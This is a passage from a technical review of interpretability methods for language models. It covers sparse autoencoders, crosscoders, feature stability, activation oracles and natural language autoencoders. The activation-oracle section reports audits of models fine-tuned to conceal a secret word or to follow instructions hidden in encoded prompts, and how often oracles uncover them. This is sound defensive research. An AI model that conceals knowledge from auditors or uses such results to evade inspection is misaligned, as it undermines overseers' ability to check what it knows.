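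The part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal to the network. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs with their subjects, but that removing the unreconstructed part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

A dictionary can also score well on explained variance by describing directions that hardly affect the model's output, a weakness that CKA shares. In 2024, Braun and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones trained to preserve the model's output. The ordinary kind had 593 features close to a single high-variance direction, while a version trained to preserve both the output and later activations had two. Changing the activations along that direction barely affected the output after the first token.

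### Curves and subspaces

Some properties may not correspond to single directions. A dictionary of four features, one per pixel, can rebuild the activations of network A perfectly. But the four activation vectors also lie on a circle, and the angle gives the lit pixel's position on the ring. The angle therefore shows that the top pixel lies between the right and the left, which the list of four features doesn't record.

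With hundreds of pixels around the ring, the description by separate features also becomes arbitrary, because four directions spaced 90 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle with at most two features active, and any rotation of them works equally well. The theorem of Peng and colleagues does not rule this out, because opposite directions cancel, which violates its recoverability condition.

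Language models contain similar structures. In 2024, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line of text along a curve, with individual features active over different ranges of the count.

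The two results show that the unit of description sometimes has to be a group of features, because a list of separately labelled directions would miss how the members of the group are related. Sparse autoencoders remain useful, since their features helped to reveal the structure in both cases.

### Matching separately trained dictionaries

A dictionary describes one layer of one network. The simplest way to compare two networks is to train a dictionary on each, run both networks on the same text, and match each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. The networks can have different widths, because the comparison uses only how active each feature is on each input.

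Lan and colleagues (2024) paired features from different language models in this way, applied similarity measures such as SVCCA to the paired directions, and found significant similarities between the models' feature spaces. Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention, and concluded that most features were similar in the two. These results fit the finding by Bangachev and colleagues that sparse features usually agree better across models than the original activations do.

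A feature without a match is harder to interpret. The other network may not encode the property, or its dictionary may have missed it. The second is a serious possibility, because even dictionaries trained on the same activations with different random seeds contain different features.

### One dictionary for several networks

Training a single dictionary on all the networks avoids the matching step. Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, give each network its own encoder and decoder but share one set of features. The features computed from one network's activations must reconstruct the activations of all the others. This helps find features the networks have in common, but makes it hard to capture a property that only one network encodes.

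A crosscoder combines the networks' activations before computing the features. For two networks with activations h₁ and h₂, it computes

z = σ(U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + b), ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁, ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂.

Each feature therefore has one value per input but two directions, d₁ in the first network and d₂ in the second. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, both for several layers of one model and for several models. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. With large amounts of training computation, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

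To find out which network a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖).

A value near 1 suggests that only the first network has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the second has it, and 0.5 suggests that they share it equally.

### When shared features look exclusive

In 2025, Minder and colleagues found that many features that appear exclusive by this measure are artefacts of the L1 penalty. For crosscoders, the penalty is

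λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖).

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the first network's activations and one of length 0.3 to the second's. As in the single-network case, the penalty shortens each reconstructed vector by λ/2. With λ = 0.8, the lengths become 0.6 and 0. The ratio of the first length to the sum of both is then 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the first network, although the true ratio is 1/1.3, or 0.77.

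The penalty also lets a crosscoder split a shared feature into two apparently exclusive ones. The penalty for a single shared feature, λz(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖), equals the total penalty for two separate features with the same activation z, λz‖d₁‖ + λz‖d₂‖.

Minder and colleagues recommended BatchTopK instead. It has no penalty that shortens the vectors, and it limits how many features can be active, so splitting a feature uses up two of that number instead of one. They also proposed a check called latent scaling, which directly estimates how much a supposedly exclusive feature contributes to the other network's activations.

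Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. The training objective adds up both networks' reconstruction errors, so it can favor a feature that helps a little with both over one that describes a single network well. One fix designates some features as shared, gives them the same directions in both networks and lightens their sparsity penalty, in the hope that they will capture what the networks have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve some features for each network and keep them out of the other's reconstruction.

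### Llama with Qwen, and GPT-OSS with DeepSeek

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders to compare language models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using a separate crosscoder for each pair. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5 per cent reserved for each model and 90 per cent shared.

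Different models split text into different tokens, so their activations don't correspond one to one. If one model keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the alignment procedure extends the shorter piece until both pieces match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. For both pairs of models, this worked on more than 99 per cent of 1,000 test passages. The researchers trained each crosscoder on 100 million such pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

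The first test of reserved features used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of two simulated models. A crosscoder with reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially with small dictionaries, but usually also produced more false positives. On the real models, reserving features made no difference to the explained variance or the accuracy of the labels.

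Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. In the second comparison, GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not anticipated, and the DeepSeek model had another party-alignment feature. The DeepSeek result is only a weak replication, because that model was made by further training a Qwen3 model. Amplifying or suppressing the main features changed the models' answers in the expected way.

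These examples came from a search for potentially concerning features, and most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some findings also depended on the random seed. With 5 per cent of features reserved, the party-alignment feature appeared in all three runs, while the American exceptionalism feature appeared in two.

Exclusivity is also hard to confirm. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between Llama and Qwen, used it to transfer a feature's direction from one model to the other, and had Claude judge whether the direction had the same effect in both. A Llama feature for floating islands received the highest possible exclusivity score, yet Qwen can presumably represent floating islands. The researchers acknowledge that their claim is about particular directions, not whether the other model has the concept. A high score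 may also mean only that the linear map failed for that direction.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

Chaudhari and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare two kinds of transformer. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the model's subnetworks, called experts. The researchers trained one five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories. Both models had the same number of weights active per token. The crosscoder used the third layer's output.

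| Features | Number | Share | How often active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts only | 910 | 4% | More often than shared features |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14% | Less often than shared features |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% | |

The boundaries between these groups are somewhat arbitrary because the length ratios did not form three separate clusters, although they usually do when researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version.

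A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models have in common, so they designated some features as shared to correct for this. Some of the other features classified as shared still had opposite directions in the two models.

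The angle between feature directions in two independently trained models means little, because rotating one model's activations changes the angle without changing the feature. Forcing a shared feature to have the same direction in both models therefore makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models trained separately, unless their axes have already been aligned.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialized features. Their counts support the claim that it learns fewer features, at least for this pair of models. The claim that the features are more specialized is doubtful, because features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than the others, and the researchers leave the question of what the features respond to for future work. Running the same comparison on two dense models with different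 seeds would show how many exclusive features appear when the architecture is the same.

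## Tests of learned dictionaries: new seeds, other sizes, random controls

Some of the differences that a crosscoder shows between two networks come from the crosscoder's own training. Some features in a dictionary trained on a single network may likewise come from the dictionary's training. Researchers test for this by retraining the dictionary from another seed, changing its size, and replacing the network or part of the dictionary with random numbers.

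### How many features recur

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds shared as few as 30 per cent of their features. The figure came from Llama 3 8B.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The runs differed only in their starting weights. They took one run as the anchor and compared each of its feature directions with all the directions in each of the other 95 runs. A feature had a match in another run if the closest direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, which is an angle of at most 46 degrees. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 runs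 in which it has a match.

The average rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable, and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable (the paper's tables differ slightly).

The figures of 30 and 75 per cent measure nearly the same thing, because the average reappearance rate is also the expected share of features that reappear in one more run. Part of the gap comes from the matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter rule, which comes from Paulo and Belrose. It pairs features one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are high enough. Gerasimov and colleagues compared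 only decoder directions. Pairing these one to one hardly changed their result (the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978), so the encoder condition is probably the more important difference.

The networks and the training also differ, and both affect stability. The table shows some of the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
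|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Stability also varies by layer. In GPT-2, 22 per cent of TopK features were unstable at layer 4 and 3 per cent at layer 10. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, and neither figure describes sparse autoencoders in general.

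Stability also does not guarantee accuracy. The ReLU dictionaries were the most stable in the table but the worst at reconstruction. Their L1 penalty makes the values of active features too small in every run, so different runs can repeat the same error.

### What the unstable features are

The unstable features, those that fail to recur, are mostly minor. In GPT-2, the average unstable feature was active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction, taking four unstable features for every stable one to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable features changed the reconstruction and the network's next-token predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

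A language model also gave the two groups different labels. Typical unstable features responded to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable from their labels alone. These results are more reassuring for someone who wants an overview of a layer than for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because rare features are more likely to be missing from the next run.

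Unstable features may still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that different runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. They support this with a toy dataset of 32-dimensional vectors, each the sum of eight features from a list of 100. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the same plane, but the features in it had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. A few directions are enough to rebuild every vector in a plane, and many choices of directions work about equally well.

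In GPT-2, the directions of unstable features are less spread out than those of stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, was 450 to 500 of the 768 available, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as for its own. This supports the explanation, but the toy example exaggerates the effect. A random 450-dimensional subspace would account for 59 per cent of the average direction in a 768-dimensional space, so some agreement between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

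They also built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often, and training the result briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, and its labels were slightly more accurate (0.850 against 0.818). But the final training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that the usual objective favors some directions specific to one run.

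### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which features would recur in others. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M with three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs.

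The stable share of the dictionary was 64 per cent with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128 and only 3 per cent with 256. Most features in the last dictionary never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16 per cent were stable. This layer has 512 units, so a description with 256 active features is hardly sparse, and sparsity is what should make one set of directions better than another.

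The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active. Combining six such statistics raised the AUC to 0.869. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which raised the AUC to 0.772.

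Features in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. Crowding might make matches too easy, since some direction will always be nearby. To test this, the researchers compared when the matched features were active. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest direction, so the matches seem to be genuine.

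This result is compatible with the idea that unstable features share a small region. A space of 450 dimensions has plenty of room for features that are far apart, so unstable features can occupy fewer dimensions overall and still be isolated from each other.

### The effect of more training data

More training makes features more reproducible, up to a point. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. Both studies gave every run the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match. It is unclear how many would still match if the order differed between runs.

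Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same reference feature, and "strict match" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

| Training activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
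|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The smallest dictionaries preserved the network's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction requires much less data than reproducible features do. Having the same partner is also weak evidence that features have the same meaning. In one pair with a moderate cosine, the feature was labeled as medical topics in one dictionary and as mathematical expressions and code in the other.

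These figures measure the effect of the data rather than the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both features have the same index in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, agreement between different seeds would probably be lower. To interpret the 28.9 per cent, we would also need the score for two separate runs with 500 million activations each.

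### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Changing a dictionary's size can change what its features mean. In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. In absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that features vary with dictionary size, and that features from dictionaries of different sizes can be combined into one dictionary. They argued that features are therefore not canonical units, meaning that no dictionary gives the single correct division of the activations.

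Peng and colleagues offer an explanation in which correct units do exist. Suppose a network has separate directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. The best dictionary depends on how many features it can use to represent these three directions.

- With one feature, it learns mostly the "pet" direction with a little of "dog" and "cat". The feature is active for every pet.
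- With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". No feature is active for every pet, so the broad feature seems to have split.
- With three, it can learn all three separately, and the broad feature returns.

They call the mixtures molecules and the original features atoms. Words that begin with "a" show a similar pattern in dictionaries trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2. The table gives the share of words in each group that activated the best feature for the letter "a".

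| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", which took over most of those words. But the larger dictionaries also allowed more active features per input. When Peng and colleagues allowed the same number in the smaller ones, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active features, and only partly from the dictionary's size.

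Allowing more active features helps prevent splitting, but in TopK dictionaries it also makes features less stable across seeds, and nobody knows the right number of active features for a real network.

A feature that recurs across seeds need not be a basic unit, because every run at the same size may find the same mixtures. Peng and colleagues suggest that clusters of similar directions, such as the features for San Francisco landmarks in Claude 3 Sonnet, are molecules that share an atom. If so, crowded features, which are the most likely to recur, would often be mixtures.

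### The uniqueness theorem and the recovery principle

Two theorems support the idea of atoms. By the first, the uniqueness theorem, if every input needs at most K of M atoms, a dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K of its features.

1. Take any other dictionary that rebuilds every activation with fewer than 2K features at a time. Because the inputs include all combinations of K atoms, this dictionary must also be able to rebuild each atom's direction by itself.
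2. Link each atom to the directions that the other dictionary uses to rebuild it.
3. Show that any group of atoms, whatever its size, has links to at least as many directions as there are atoms in the group.
4. A result called Hall's theorem then guarantees that every atom can have a linked direction of its own. The other dictionary must therefore contain at least M directions, so it isn't smaller.

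The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. For a dictionary of size m, define

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M,

which adds up the frequencies of all the atoms beyond the m most common. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size recovers every atom for which

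pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Suppose the frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and C is 4. T(m) is then about 1/2ᵐ, so a dictionary of size 10 recovers at least the eight most common atoms, and one of size 20 at least the first 18.

The proof compares combinations of atoms. A dictionary that can rebuild inputs about tennis in England needs directions that span nearly the same plane as the atoms for "tennis" and "England". If it can also rebuild inputs about tennis in France, it needs directions that span nearly the same plane as the atoms for "tennis" and "France". The two planes meet only along the direction for "tennis", so the dictionary has to contain a direction close to that one.

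The theorem assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active features and that no atom always occurs with another. A separate theorem covers families such as pets and dogs. The guarantee is weak if frequencies fall slowly. If they fall as the inverse square of an atom's rank, it covers only a number of atoms proportional to √m, although dictionaries recovered many more in simulations.

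The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out the unstable planes in the toy data of Gerasimov and colleagues, because twenty directions in one plane violate the theorem's recoverability condition. Real activations may contain both structure that meets this condition and structure that violates it.

### Tests of the atomic theory

If the theory is right, small dictionaries should share many features with all larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They used 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

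In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Matching features by when they were active gave 60 and 66 per cent. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal components, which depend heavily on the data, shared at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent, so the similarity of the datasets alone does not explain the result.

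They also looked for known hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. At every level, the features that best matched the known categories came from one of the two largest dictionaries. This is the clearest evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only replace broad features with narrower ones.

The theory predicts that dictionaries will share features but doesn't predict how many, so both 26 and 59 per cent are consistent with it. The results also don't show that the shared features are atoms, since useful mixtures could persist too. An embedding of a whole text may be organized differently from the residual stream at a single token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

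The seed experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues give some indirect evidence about residual streams. The table shows the stable share at two dictionary sizes and roughly how many features that share implies.

| Network and layer | 16,384 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% (7,300) | 43.2% (28,300) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% (8,400) | 31.6% (20,700) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68.1% (11,200) | 50.9% (33,400) |

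The share of stable features fell in all three cases, but their number more than doubled. We would expect this if larger dictionaries recovered more atoms along with more noise. It doesn't show that the small dictionary's stable features are still present in the large one, which is the most important prediction.

Leask and colleagues are right that no dictionary so far gives the one correct list of features. The tests on embedding models are consistent with this, since about 30 per cent of the small dictionary's directions did not persist. The disagreement is about whether features would become stable in a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity, and the results from embedding models suggest that many would.

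### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Recurrence across seeds and sizes can't show whether a dictionary describes anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the features. An accurate label is therefore not evidence of learning. Even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so a feature can respond to one word and a label can correctly name that word.

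Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialized GPT-2 and also found features with high label scores. But over a wide range of matching thresholds, few of these features recurred across seeds, while a large group of the trained network's features did. At least for GPT-2, recurrence can therefore distinguish trained from untrained networks when label scores cannot.

### Synthetic data with known features

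Korznikov and colleagues tested whether dictionaries find the right features in synthetic data, where those features are known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active in each vector. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs failed to recover them. BatchTopK explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions, so the data contained enough information and the other designs must have failed because of how they train. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of the vectors and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs then explained 71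 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues treat this as a failure, but it follows from the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues. The two groups agree about what a dictionary contains and differ only in what they count as success. A dictionary that recovers the most common 8 per cent of features can be correct about those features and still be badly incomplete.

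The near-total failure with equally common features is harder to reconcile with the theory's favorable predictions for larger dictionaries. The recovery principle applies only to dictionaries with close to the lowest possible error, and ordinary training did not reach that level in three of the four designs, even with ideal settings. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real networks, because TopK dictionaries did no better than the others in the next set of controls.

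### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare trained dictionaries with versions in which one part stayed random throughout training. The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. The probe columns give the accuracy of a linear probe on the one or five features that best separate a concept's positive and negative examples. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The last column gives scores for attempts to change one fact in the network's answers without changing others.

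| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They conclude that the random versions match trained dictionaries on the standard measures. This overstates how well the random versions did, because the headline comparison uses different random versions for different measures. No single version came close to the trained dictionary on every measure. Across all the networks and layers, the trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for one-feature probes and 20 of 30 for edits. The gaps were still surprisingly small, given that parts of the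 other dictionaries were random.

Label accuracy was also similar, at 90 per cent for the trained dictionary and 88 per cent for the one kept near its random start. With a frozen encoder, which fixes the pattern of activity each feature responds to, only about 30 per cent of features had labels more than 70 per cent accurate.

The version kept near its random start can also learn a great deal about a given feature f, so it is not a purely random control. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value r. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with f. But r and f are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, so the vector 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed and has a cosine of about 0.6 with f. Unrelated directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to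 learn exactly when f is present, which is what the labels test.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary dictionaries also stay close to their random starts. After 5 per cent of training, one JumpReLU dictionary already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved. The seed experiments conflict with this suspicion for finished dictionaries. If two runs each learned a direction with a cosine of only about 0.6 to f, as above, the two directions would have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other and would fail the usual test of 0.7. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 65,536 features on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 48 per cent of the features passed that test in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, so those features must have moved far from their random starts.

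Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The criticism is convincing. A new design should clearly outperform the partly random versions before anyone takes its scores as evidence of meaningful features.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

The probe scores above compare one dictionary with another. Someone who wants to detect a known property could also train a linear probe directly on the activations. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders for probing, as evidence that dictionaries generalize poorly across tasks. They also cite studies in which other methods often did better on practical tasks. In one, Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language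 models. In another, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A dictionary can make the information in activations easier to use, though it can't add any. For example, a linear probe can't separate horizontal from vertical pixels using network A's activations, but with one feature per pixel it could do so by adding the features for right and left. This helps in practice only if the dictionary happens to contain suitable features, and a nonlinear probe with enough labelled examples could learn the same rule from the activations.

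In 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues responded to results of this kind by recommending sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. Probes can't replace them for discovery, because researchers don't train probes for properties they haven't thought of, such as the copyright refusals that surprised Jiralerspong and Bricken.

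## Descriptions of activations written by language models

A dictionary can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. A newer group of methods uses a language model to describe activations directly. The researcher inserts an activation vector where the model normally receives the vector for a word, and the model describes what the inserted vector encodes.

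Language models can describe activations because a transformer turns every token into a vector before its first layer, and a vector from another source can take a token's place. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, used language models that had not been trained for the task. In the same year, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations, a task they named LatentQA.

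### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such a model much more broadly. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model (the model under study), usually with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains the activations' layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question, such as whether a film review is positive.

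After the oracle's second layer, the procedure replaces the vector h at each placeholder with

h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is an activation vector from the target model. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 1) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation vector but not its length. Earlier work had overwritten h completely, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the same layer, the vectors there grew 100,000-fold during training.

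The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

- 64,000 ask about instructions that the target model received, such as the tone it had to adopt.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, for example whether a statement is true or whether a text mentions London.
- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

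The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one graphics card.

### Results outside the training tasks

The main tests used target models with knowledge that never appears in the text they read. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best such method 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four such tasks, although their training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

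These results depend on some choices that would be hard to make in practice. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions identified 4.4 per cent of the secret words from the activations of the whole prompt, and 21.6 per cent from those of a single well-chosen token. An auditor who doesn't know the secret word can't tell which token is best.

An oracle can also answer many questions by recovering the input text from the activations, which tells us nothing we couldn't learn by reading the text. In 2025, Li and colleagues designed a test called PersonaQA to rule this out. The target model learns invented facts about 100 people, and the oracle then receives activations from a text that contains only a person's name. Oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per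 cent. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so their activations may not encode the facts reliably.

### Which layers an oracle can read

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the target model. On new classification tasks, accuracy was similar at all three depths. It held up at 33 and 66 per cent, which were not used in training, but fell sharply at 0 and 10 per cent. They suggest that accuracy fell because early layers contain less of the relevant information and differ too much from the layers used in training. Fitting new probes to the early layers would show how much each explanation contributes.

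The layer matters more for secrets. The same oracles did worse on all three kinds of hidden information at 75 per cent depth than at 50 per cent. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found the opposite for Qwen3.6-27B, whose oracle identified the secret word 6 per cent of the time at 50 per cent depth and 41 per cent at 75 per cent. Of the three depths tested for Gemma-2-9B, 25 per cent worked best. So although an oracle can accept activations from many layers, finding the layer where it works best requires examples with known answers.

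### Natural language autoencoders

Someone has to choose the question an oracle answers, and that question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no question. It trains two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation vector into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. If the reconstructed vector is close to the original, the text must carry much of the information in the original.

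1. Run the target model on ordinary text, record the activations of one layer (usually in the middle or later), and scale each vector to length 1.
2. Make two copies of the target model. The verbaliser is a full copy, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the chosen one.
3. Ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarize what a language model would find important at the end of each passage. Train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. This is the warm start.
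4. Let the verbaliser write its own descriptions, and use reinforcement learning to make descriptions with a small reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary language.
5. At the same time, train the reconstructor to reduce its error on these descriptions.

If h is the original vector, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation vector, the fraction of variance explained is

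1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Always predicting the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics cards.

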